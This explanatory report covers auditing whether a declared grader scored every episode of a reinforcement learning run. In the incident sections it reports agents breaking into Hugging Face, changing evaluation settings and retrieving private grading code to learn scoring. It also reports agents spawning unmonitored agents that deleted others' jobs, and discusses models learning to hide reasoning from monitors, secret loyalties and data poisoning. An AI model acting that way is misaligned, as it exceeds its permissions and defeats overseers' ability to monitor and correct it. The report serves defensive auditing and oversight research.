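# Verifying that the declared grader scored every episode of a reinforcement learning run

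## What is a grader, and what would it take to show that the declared one was used?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training where a language model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A grader is whatever turns an attempt into a score. It may be a second neural network, an AI judge with written instructions, or an ordinary program such as a test suite. Because the grader determines which behaviour is encouraged, anyone who wants to know what a developer trained a model to do has reason to ask what the grader was.

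A developer can declare its grader by fixing the grader's weights, prompt, code and settings before the run starts and publishing a fingerprint of them. Checking afterwards that this grader produced all the scores is a separate and harder task. It is part of a wider subject, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised modification. The paper lists insiders, misaligned AI agents and foreign states among the possible attackers. An insider already has a login to the training cluster and doesn't need to break in. A misconfigured server can also put the wrong grader into a run by accident.

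There is no settled method for showing that the declared grader was used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers the related problem of verifying that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution", a written statement of principles. It describes this as possible in principle but leaves the practical method as an open problem.

### One step of training

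A run repeats one cycle thousands of times. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides the cycle into six stages. The training program draws a batch of tasks. The current model writes several complete answers to each task, and each answer is one episode. The program sends every answer to the grader in a request called a grader call, and the grader returns a numerical reward. The program then converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the other answers to the same task. It uses the advantages to compute how far to raise or lower the probability of each word fragment in each answer, with a cap so that no single batch moves the model too far. Finally, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Most large systems generate answers on separate software, so the program must also copy the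 new weights there before the next cycle.

A training run can involve millions of grader calls. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each question. That makes about 5.3 million scored answers.

DeepSeek computed advantages with a method that Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called group relative policy optimisation:

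A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r is the list of rewards for all the answers to one task, r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is that answer's advantage. The average of the list is mean(r), and std(r) is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. The optimiser makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

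In Verma's example, four answers to a maths question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four rewards were equal, every r_i would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

Under this formula, a count of substituted scores understates how many episodes they affected, because one substituted score can change the training signal for every answer in its group. Suppose a substitute grader, meaning anything that scores an episode in place of the declared one, gives the second answer a 1. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0, 1, so the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43. The second answer, which is wrong, gets an advantage of +0.58 instead of −1. The two correct answers drop from +1 to +0.58, and the remaining wrong answer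 drops from −1 to −1.73. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, one substituted score can change the training signal for 16 answers.

### Three kinds of grader

The simplest graders are programs. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives two examples. For the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with 77. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, the program runs the model's code and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

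Even when the grader is a program, its source code alone does not determine the score. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is retiring, specifies a Python grader by its source code and an "image tag", a label that fixes the exact versions of sixteen software packages. Execution stops after two minutes, and any error counts as a 0. The same code could therefore give the same answer a 1 on a fast machine and a 0 on a slow one.

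A learned reward model is a neural network trained to predict a judgement of quality. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model was a language model with an added final layer, called a "reward head", that turns the network's internal state into a single number.

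That last layer is small and easy to leave out of a declaration. In the Hugging Face forum thread *LlamaForSequenceClassification class and its results?*, datashovel asked about a warning that appeared on loading a Llama model as a classifier. Another user posted the full message, which said that the scoring layer was missing from the file and the software had newly initialised it. A reply in a second thread, *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models*, explains that the software fills such missing weights with random numbers. Two servers could therefore load the same base file, both matching the published hash, and return unrelated scores.

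An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that reads instructions and gives a mark. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) prints a prompt that gives the judge a question, an answer and a rubric, and asks for one overall rating from 1 to 10. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge instead decides yes or no on each criterion, and the program adds up the weights of the criteria marked yes and divides by the highest possible total. The same rubric can be used in either procedure, so a hash of the rubric does not show which one ran.

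The choice of judge model also matters a great deal. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model under five different judges, with the same rubrics and prompt template. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. The study trained only one small model, but its scores on science questions also varied clearly with the judge, from 0.345 to 0.406. A developer who published the rubric but not the judge would omit a large part of what determined the result.

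The declaration has to cover different things for each kind of grader:

| Grader | What the developer has to hash |
|---|---|
| Program | Source code, test cases and reference answers, package versions, time and memory limits, the score for an error |
| Learned reward model | All weights including the score head, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units), the template that joins task and answer, number format, length limit |
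| AI judge | Model weights, prompt template, rubric or constitution, decoding settings such as temperature and random seed, the rule for reading a score out of the reply |

Many runs use several graders. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "reward router" that sends each answer to the reward function for its task. DeepSeek added several rewards together. The declaration for such a run needs to include each grader, the routing rule and the formula for combining scores.

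Some graders also change during the run by design. *EvoRubrics* trains its rubric writer alongside the main model, and *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which the developer keeps retraining the reward model on fresh answers. One hash cannot cover such a run, so the developer has to declare each version and the training steps it was used for.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string. The widely used SHA-256 returns 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

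These properties let a developer publish a file's hash as a commitment, which fixes the file without revealing it. If the developer later produces a different file, anyone can see that its hash doesn't match. An outsider could find short or easily guessed data by hashing every possibility, such as all ten ratings from 1 to 10, so the developer adds a random string before hashing and discloses it only when revealing the data. With a tree of hashes, a developer can commit to millions of records at once.

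A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A grading service could sign a receipt for each call, binding one input, one grader and one score. The receipt would show who vouched for the score and would expose later edits by anyone without the key, but it would not show that the score was honest. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model a commercial service ran, rejects receipts as sufficient evidence because the party that signs them is the party under suspicion.

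Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its reward model before a run. An auditor visits, hashes the file on the cluster's disk, and gets a match. During the run, however, the training program sends its answers to a network address, and the process listening there has loaded an older version of the reward model. The auditor missed this because they checked the file on disk but not the process that scored the answers.

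Customers of commercial AI services face much the same gap. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that trusting such a service requires verifiable measurements of both the weights and the software that runs the model. Song observes that recomputing outputs works when the checker holds the weights, the full input and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model never does. A developer can, however, give all three to an auditor of a training run.

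### The five claims

The statement "The declared grader scored this run" makes five claims, and each can fail while the other four hold. Four of them (identity, input, computation and use) concern each call in the record. The fifth, completeness, concerns whether the record contains every call. Because all five are about the grader, they do not rule out other ways of corrupting a model. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through the training tasks alone, without changing the reward program.

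*Identity* means that the grading service loaded the declared artefact. Suppose the service restarts before a run and loads last month's reward model. It receives the right answers, computes its scores correctly and handles every episode, and the optimiser uses those scores, but they come from the wrong model. A hash helps detect this error if someone computes it on what the service loaded and not on a copy.

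*Input* means that the grader received what the developer declared it would receive. DeepSeek's helpfulness model assessed only the final summary of each response, while its safety model assessed the whole response, including the reasoning. If a bug had sent only summaries to the safety model, the right model would have run correctly on the wrong text, and harmful material in the reasoning would have gone unpenalised. For an AI judge, the text inserted into the prompt template counts as input, while the template's fixed wording falls under identity.

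*Computation* means that the score is the output of the loaded grader on that input. A service could load the declared model, receive the full answer, and return the stored score of a similar earlier answer without running the model. A default score counts as the grader's output only if the developer has declared the rule that produces it. OpenAI's model grader, for example, returns 0 whenever the judge's reply is not a number.

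*Completeness* means that every episode went through this process. Suppose a second group of machines scores 2% of the episodes with another grader and writes nothing to the log. Every record the auditor opens will be in order, because those episodes have no records. The substitution rate, f, is the share of grader calls answered by something other than the declared grader, so here f is 0.02. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, with one call per answer, even an f of 0.001 would mean that something else scored about 5,300 answers.

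*Use* means that the optimiser trained on the score that the grader returned. Liu and colleagues depart from this for a good reason. When two judges disagree about an answer by more than a set threshold, their program replaces that answer's reward with the average of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero. This happened to about 5% of answers in one of their set-ups. The optimiser receives neither judge's score for these answers, although both scores are genuine. The departure is acceptable because Liu and colleagues published the rule. If a developer had declared only the two judges, the same rule would make the use claim false without affecting the other four claims. The declaration therefore has to include the arithmetic between score and advantage, including additions such as DeepSeek's bonus for the share of words in the target language.

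## Has the grading in a training run gone wrong unnoticed, and how small a share matters?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some graders used to train several of their models had read text that the company meant to keep from them. Both companies found out only after training at least some of the affected models. These were accidents, and the declared graders did run, but on the wrong text. Of the five claims, identity therefore held and input failed. The incidents still bear on substitution because they show how long a large developer can be mistaken about its own grading.

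### Graders that read the chain of thought

The text was the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to deceive someone or is gaming a test. If a grader also reads it and marks down answers whose reasoning looks bad, training teaches the model to write better-looking reasoning without necessarily improving its behavior. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

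The first fault that Anthropic reported in 2026 affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, attributes the fault to a technical error that let the chain of thought influence the reward. In all of the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share occurred in the later parts of training.

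Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview reported a much larger case. An error in some training environments had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases a learned reward model received the reasoning. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the February account of Opus 4.6 was already incomplete when Anthropic published it.

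In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 disclosed more accidental grading of the chain of thought, in "a small fraction of episodes". In August the company issued new estimates, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*: 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Opus 4.6 is more than twenty times February's. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because the August estimates count only the leaked episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

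The company's view of the damage also changed. In April it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. SHADE-Arena tests that ability by asking a model to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. On attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models. By August, according to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believed that the leak had substantially reduced how much a monitor could learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning. The SHADE-Arena result alone is weak evidence for that, since Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors.

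OpenAI found its faults by building a system to detect this kind of leak and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's findings and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of grading, based on published samples of the models' reasoning and what it had heard about the company's efforts. Neither source could have revealed the leak.

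Neither hashing the grader nor replay (running the declared grader again on the logged input) would have caught any of these faults. If the log accurately recorded what the grader received, it included the chain of thought, so the replayed score would match the original. To catch these faults, an auditor has to compare the grader's actual input with the input the developer declared.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes two ways to check whether the chain of thought is affecting the reward by mistake. A person can read 100 random samples of the exact text that entered the reward function. This would probably have exposed the fault that affected 8% of episodes, provided the reader knew that the chain of thought was not supposed to be there. A program can also change only the chain of thought in sampled episodes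 and check whether the score changes. Redwood guesses that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The other fault affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would miss it about 99 times in 100.

Two other failures in the August report look more like a breach of completeness, although neither involved a grader. For almost a year, traffic from the outside workers who give Anthropic feedback on its models carried an "internal use" flag, so it bypassed the classifiers that screen for biological misuse. About 133 million exchanges went unscreened. Separately, the filters Anthropic had set up to remove a particular set of transcripts from its training data were misconfigured. They removed nothing for several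 generations of models, and nobody noticed. In both cases, Anthropic thought a check was running on material that the check never received. A grader that stopped receiving some of its calls without anyone noticing would be the same sort of failure.

### Secret loyalties and the people who could plant them

The deliberate case that most worries researchers is a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne say a model has one if someone has trained it to scheme on its own initiative for an attacker's interests, across many situations and without waiting for a signal. Basic backdoors, in which a particular phrase triggers the harmful behaviour, are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users get past the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked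 the situational awareness, intelligence and agency that a secret loyalty requires, but might acquire them soon.

A substitute grader could help plant such a loyalty. If some episodes went to a grader that slightly preferred answers favouring one person or government, the optimiser would make those answers more likely. The training tasks and the declared grader's file would still look normal. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless consider poisoned training data the main danger and give other routes lower priority. That ranking is reasonable because anyone can post a poisoned document on the web, but substituting the grader requires access to the training system.

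That access makes someone an insider, and it can be stolen. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese intelligence operatives use the credentials of several engineers to enter an AI company. In the training system, a spy using an employee's valid login is hard to tell apart from the employee.

Executives are insiders too. An engineer who wants to change a grader may need a colleague's approval, but an executive may be able to instruct both of them. Executives also have a say in who sees the logs, and one of them may sign the statement that the company used its declared grader. They may also have a motive, since a model secretly loyal to the head of the company would benefit that person most. A control that ends in an executive's approval may satisfy the company, but outsiders need evidence that holds up even if that executive is dishonest.

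AI agents are insiders because companies give them similar access. Anthropic's internal uses of Mythos Preview include model training and security work, although the model may not manage access controls. The dangers the company assesses include a model poisoning its successors' training data. In April, it rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by its models as very low.

An agent can also do damage without such a plan. In one incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of old instructions. Anthropic found out when the new agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

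In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This incident shows that agents can reach a company's scoring systems without permission, and that wanting a better score may be motive enough, though changing an evaluation's settings is not the same as replacing the grader in a training run.

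### How small a share could matter

The closest evidence on small shares comes from poisoning studies, in which researchers alter the training data but not the scoring. Banerjee and Aarne cite Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents. The number needed hardly changed with model size, so the share needed falls as the training set grows. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who studied 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

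Neither result transfers directly to graders. A model learns from a document by imitating it, so an attacker can write out the behaviour they want, whereas a grader can only score answers the model has already produced. If none of the 16 answers to a task shows the behaviour, a substitute grader cannot reward it. A substitute grader is therefore probably a poor tool for teaching a model to react to an arbitrary phrase it has never seen, though it should work better for strengthening a tendency the model already shows occasionally.

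The overall share also doesn't show how the altered episodes are distributed. Anthropic's smallest fault affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, but all of them concerned one kind of request. In a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 0.01% would be about 530 answers, or 33 groups of 16. These might make little difference if they were spread across every subject, but if they were all the answers on one subject, all the model's grading on that subject would be altered. Redwood Research thought Anthropic's fault could plausibly have affected behaviour despite its small size, especially because so much of it came near the end of training.

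Redwood Research developed the argument furthest in its review of the OpenAI faults. OpenAI had offered two main pieces of evidence that the leak did little harm. Showing the grader the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on its scores, and a standard measure of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood accepted this as moderately strong evidence and reported that it removed about 80% of the concern the leak would otherwise have caused.

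The remaining concern is that some effects may be too small for those measurements to detect. OpenAI compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not, using pairs of graders with slightly different prompts as a baseline. Redwood points out that such pairs might disagree on 3% of episodes because of the wording alone, which could hide a 1% effect from seeing the chain of thought.

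In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 episodes in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right for a rate of 1%.) Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That share would still be 150 million tokens, all training the model in the same direction. The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals while its reasoning stayed readable in every other respect, so the standard measure would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

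The argument rests on an assumption about how weak pressures scale:

N_eff = N × (σ_c / σ_r)

Here N is the number of training episodes, σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward, and σ_c is that of the part of the reward that comes from the weak influence. N_eff is the number of episodes that would change the model by the same amount if the weak influence were the only thing affecting the reward. If σ_c is one ten-thousandth of σ_r, the weak influence would change the model as much over a billion episodes as it would over 100,000 episodes in which nothing else affected the reward. Redwood expects this relationship to hold for simple training methods that change the model in small steps. It knows of no strong evidence against this, but says the leading companies' training teams probably know much more.

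By the same reasoning, if a substitute grader scored a share f of the run's N episodes purely on a hidden criterion, the effect would be roughly that of training on that criterion alone for f × N episodes. This estimate could be too high, because the declared grader might penalise the behaviour the substitute rewarded whenever it appeared in the other episodes.

The estimate could also be too low, because some training methods amplify small differences. DeepSeek's formula does so by dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. If 16 answers would all receive the same score, but a substitute grader raises one score by 0.01, that answer's advantage becomes +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Raising it by 0.5 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the size of the change. In a group like this, a grader with a very slight preference has as much influence as one with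 a strong one.

Redwood tentatively put the chance at 3% that the accidental grading of their chain of thought had taught OpenAI's models to leave power-seeking goals or other worrying material out of it. OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and the properties it examined did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought that much less training might change rarer features, such as an occasional mention of a bad motive.

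None of these studies measured how many grader calls a substitute would have to answer before the model changed. Souly, Bowen and their colleagues altered data, and OpenAI's experiments concerned what a grader could see. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model several times, giving a second grader with a known preference a larger share of the calls each time, and record the lowest share at which the finished model showed that preference. The threshold would probably depend on how often the model initially showed the behaviour the second grader prefers, and on whether the substituted calls were scattered or concentrated on a few kinds of task. Without such measurements, an auditor cannot assume that any substitution rate is harmless.

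## Where on the way to a score can a different grader answer?

A training program usually sends each answer to its grader through a chain of other programs, which find a free copy of the grader, wait for a reply and turn that reply into a number. Engineers designed this chain to keep a large run going when machines fail or get busy. Some of its ordinary features can also change which grader scores an answer, or supply a score when no grader has replied, without stopping the run.

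### The path of one grader call

Ding's *Reward Loop* describes the path to a score in verl, an open-source training framework. A call begins in environment code, which the developer writes for each kind of task. If the grader is an AI judge, this code puts the task and the answer into a prompt template and chooses settings such as the temperature. A client library then sends the request to a router, a program with a single address that spreads calls among several grading servers. The request usually includes the name of the model that should answer. Each server runs a replica, or copy, of the grader with an inference engine such as vLLM, which loads the weights and computes the output. The environment code extracts a score from the reply, and the score waits in a buffer until the rest of the batch is ready for the optimiser.

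The training program can pick the wrong grader before it sends any request. verl uses a built-in reward function whenever the configuration doesn't name a custom one, so a run whose configuration file has lost one line may still start, with a different grader. A hash of the configuration file is weak evidence of the grader's identity when the file gives only an address or path, because someone can replace what is there without changing the file. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes a single setting that accepts either the web address of a reward server or the path of a Python file. In NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the developer gives a file path and a number format. One of Ding's examples sends answers to OpenAI's commercial service. A developer who grades that way doesn't have the judge's weights and so cannot hash them.

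Environment code also determines what the grader reads. When an attempt consists of several outputs, verl sends a learned reward model only the last one. *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* describes how VeRL-Omni, a related framework for image and audio models, compresses each picture to JPEG before sending it out, so the scorer never receives the exact picture the model produced. OpenRLHF's example reward server has a limit of 8,192 tokens, while the guide's example training command lets the model write up to 64,000. A developer who combined the two would have to declare which part of a long answer the grader reads. These choices are not faults, but any of them makes the input claim false if the developer has declared that the grader receives the whole attempt.

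### Names and replicas

Whoever runs a grading server chooses the model's name, and nothing ties that name to particular weights. The example client in swift's *Reward Model* fetches the server's list of models and uses whichever name comes first. If someone restarts the server with another model, a restarted client picks up the new name and continues without an error. Teams also use movable aliases such as "latest" so they can upgrade a model without editing every program that calls it. During a training run, such an upgrade replaces the declared grader between one call and the next.

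A grading server could load an old grader even when the path it is given is correct. Verma describes this problem with the model in training, where a program loads weights from an outdated copy inside its container (the packaged set of files it runs from) instead of from shared storage.

One outdated reward worker can affect most of a run. VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* describes a program that sends each finished answer to a randomly chosen reward worker. If one worker in eight used last month's grader, the substitution rate would be 12.5%, or about 670,000 calls in a run the size of R1-Zero's. With 16 answers per group, about 88% of groups would contain at least one score from the old grader. Wherever the two graders disagreed, the old grader's score would change the advantages of the whole group.

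In a trial traffic split, an engineer deliberately sends a few percent of live calls to a new version and compares the results. This is good practice in a commercial service, but in a training run of R1-Zero's size, a 1% trial would mean that an undeclared grader scored about 53,000 episodes.

Replicas can also differ in precision. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory and often time, so an operator short of hardware may run some replicas that way. Verma warns that a teacher model compressed to 4 bits can give unstable rewards, typically in the first 50 or so steps of training. Servers of nominally the same model can differ greatly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which some vendors of the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

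An engine can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model, without changing the base model's file, so the base model's hash still matches. Changing an AI judge's prompt also leaves its weights the same. In verl, the prompt template and the rule for reading the score are in the developer's own reward function, not with the model.

### Calls that fail, repeat or never happen

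When a call fails, these frameworks often record a 0 and continue. verl has an optional time limit, and an answer that exceeds it gets 0. Ding's example judge gives 0 when the program cannot find a number in the reply. Verma warns that if a reward function returns nothing, the trainer silently records a 0, and advises developers to treat this as a fatal error while testing.

Scoring a failed grading call as 0 can distort training. A group of 16 correct answers should have no effect on the model, but if the call for one answer times out and that answer is scored 0, DeepSeek's formula gives it an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. The optimiser then makes a correct answer less likely. With a learned reward model, a 0 can instead be too high. OpenRLHF's default limits on rewards are −10 and 10, so in a group where most answers score about −3, the 0 from a failed call could be the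 highest reward.

Timeouts are also more likely for some answers than others. According to a comment in verl's code, a long, degenerate answer can make a text-matching rule run for a very long time. If slow answers are mostly long ones, the default score acts as an undeclared penalty on length.

The same checking code can also behave differently depending on where it runs. A maths checker in verl had a time limit that worked only in a program's main thread, so it raised an error when grading workers called it from other threads. One repair switched the time limit off, and a later one moved the checker into a separate process with a 30-second limit. These repairs changed how the checker handled slow answers without changing its mathematical rules.

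Retries are easier to justify, because networks drop connections. They are harmless if the grader always gives the same score to the same input. An AI judge that samples its reply may give different scores, and Ding's example judge runs at a temperature of 0.7. If a judge passed a borderline answer 30% of the time and a program kept the best of three attempts, the answer would pass about 66% of the time. Every score the program kept would come from the declared grader, so replaying one of them would not reveal the problem. The program would breach completeness by leaving the discarded attempts out of the record.

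The training log can also omit ordinary retries. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, OpenAI's Python client retries twice automatically before reporting a timeout. In an earlier version of verl's *Reward Loop*, the router made up to three attempts for each request it received. If such a client called such a router, one call in the training log could correspond to nine requests at the servers. Unless each request carries an attempt number, an auditor who compares the log with the servers' records cannot tell a retry from a call that someone left out of the log.

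Caches store earlier work for reuse, and some are riskier than others. Verma describes prefix caching, which reuses the computation on text that several requests share, as exact. Storing that intermediate work in 8-bit numbers is not exact. When Verma tried it on a model writing answers, about 40% of the tokens differed from those of the uncompressed version at the same seed and temperature. A cache of finished scores can also outlast the grader that produced them. If the data already has a score attached, verl's code returns that score without calling the grader. This avoids grading an answer twice, but it would also return a score left over from an earlier grader.

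Finally, the program can change a score after the grader has returned it. OpenRLHF can clip the score, rescale it, subtract a penalty for length, or replace it with a fixed value such as −0.5 when an answer reaches the length limit. These edits make the use claim false unless the developer has declared them.

| Feature | Why engineers use it | Claim it can break | Evidence that would expose a breach |
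|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to another grader after a timeout | Keeps the run going during an outage | Identity | Hash of the grader that answered, server records from the time of the failure |
| Repeated attempts | Networks drop connections | Completeness, if some attempts are missing from the record | Numbered attempts in both the client's and the server's records |
| Default score on an error | One bad reply doesn't halt a batch | Computation | An error code beside the score, replay of failed calls |
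| Cache of finished scores | Avoids grading the same answer twice | Computation, and identity if the score came from an older grader | Grader hash beside each cached score, replay |
| Movable alias | Allows upgrades without editing every program | Identity | Hash of the weights at every load |
| Trial traffic split | Tests a new version on live calls | Identity | History of the router's settings, grader hash for each call |
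| Lower-precision replica | Saves memory and time | Identity | Number format in the server's start-up record, replay at the declared precision |
| Swapped adapter or prompt | Lets one base model do several jobs | Identity | Hashes of the adapter and the prompt template |
| Edit to the score after grading | Limits extreme rewards, discourages overlong answers | Use | The grader's score and the final reward, side by side |

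### Telling an outage from a substitution

Declaring a fallback grader makes unauthorized substitutions harder to detect, because some substitutions are now allowed. Suppose a developer declares that a smaller backup judge will answer whenever the main one takes longer than two minutes. An overloaded server would then produce log entries in which the main judge timed out and the backup answered, but so would an insider who diverted selected calls to the backup. The backup's hash matches the declaration in both cases, so checking the hash can't distinguish them.

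Counting the failures doesn't settle the matter. If calls failed independently at a steady 2%, a run of R1-Zero's size would have about 106,000 failures, give or take a few hundred, and an extra 5,300 (0.1% of calls) would stand out. But real failure rates probably vary, because load does. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the grading load while a model was trained to write code for graphics processors. The number of calls in ten seconds ranged from none to more than 180. Grading also took more computing time as training went on, because more of the model's programs compiled and had to be run. Swings like these could easily hide an extra 5,300 failures.

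An auditor can learn more by checking which calls failed. A faulty server should affect every kind of task using it at the time, so failures concentrated in one subject need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since some subjects produce longer answers and so more timeouts. The auditor can rerun the failed calls on the declared grader, and an answer that caused a program to stall should usually do so again. A brief network fault can't be reproduced this way, so the auditor would need the server's records of faults at that moment, which an insider may also control.

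Commercial incentives help explain why fallbacks are so common. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market already rewards companies for keeping AI systems running, because outages cost them revenue, but that integrity gets too little attention. Training code shows a similar priority. JoyboyBrian (2025), in *[algo] feat*, added support to verl for AI judges on commercial services that limit how many requests a customer may send. The change returns a score of 0 when a request times out, with the stated aim of letting training continue even if grading fails. At the example limit of 100 requests a minute, grading the 512 answers in one step of R1-Zero's training would take more than five minutes, which gives a team a strong reason to accept an occasional made-up score.

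### A month of misrouted requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults in the service that runs its Claude models for customers. The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

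Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. According to FAUN.dev's timeline, the correction reached Google's cloud platform on 16 September and Amazon's on 18 September. The overlap with two other faults made the symptoms harder to interpret. InfoQ (2025) reports that the trouble first looked like normal variation in performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

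This happened in a service for customers rather than a training run, but the routing works in much the same way. A similar fault in a grading service might last longer, because customers read Claude's answers and complained about them, whereas nobody reads most of the scores in a training run, and a 6 that should have been a 7 looks normal. If the fault affected 0.8% of calls, that would be about 43,000 calls in a run of R1-Zero's size.

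Another of the faults would have been especially harmful in an AI judge. Karvonen and colleagues describe it as a bug that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. When a judge replies with a single mark, the most likely token is usually the mark it should give. If the bug blocked that token, the judge would give either a different mark, which the program would accept, or an unreadable reply, which a program like Ding's would score as zero.

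Anthropic also denied degrading the service deliberately, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). That may well be true, but customers could not check it from the answers they received. An auditor of a training run would likewise have to rely on the developer's word if the log gave only the name of the model that was meant to answer.

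### Rules for a run that someone will audit

The developer should declare every permitted fallback before the run starts, including what triggers it, where the call goes, what score results and how often it may happen. The same declaration should fix the time limits, the number of retries, which attempt counts and the rules for caches. Anything not declared counts as a substitution, even a trial traffic split that an engineer started with good intentions. Declaring all this takes almost no computing time, but it reduces flexibility. A team that finds a bug in its grader mid-run can't just patch the server, and has to publish a new version and record the step at which that version took over.

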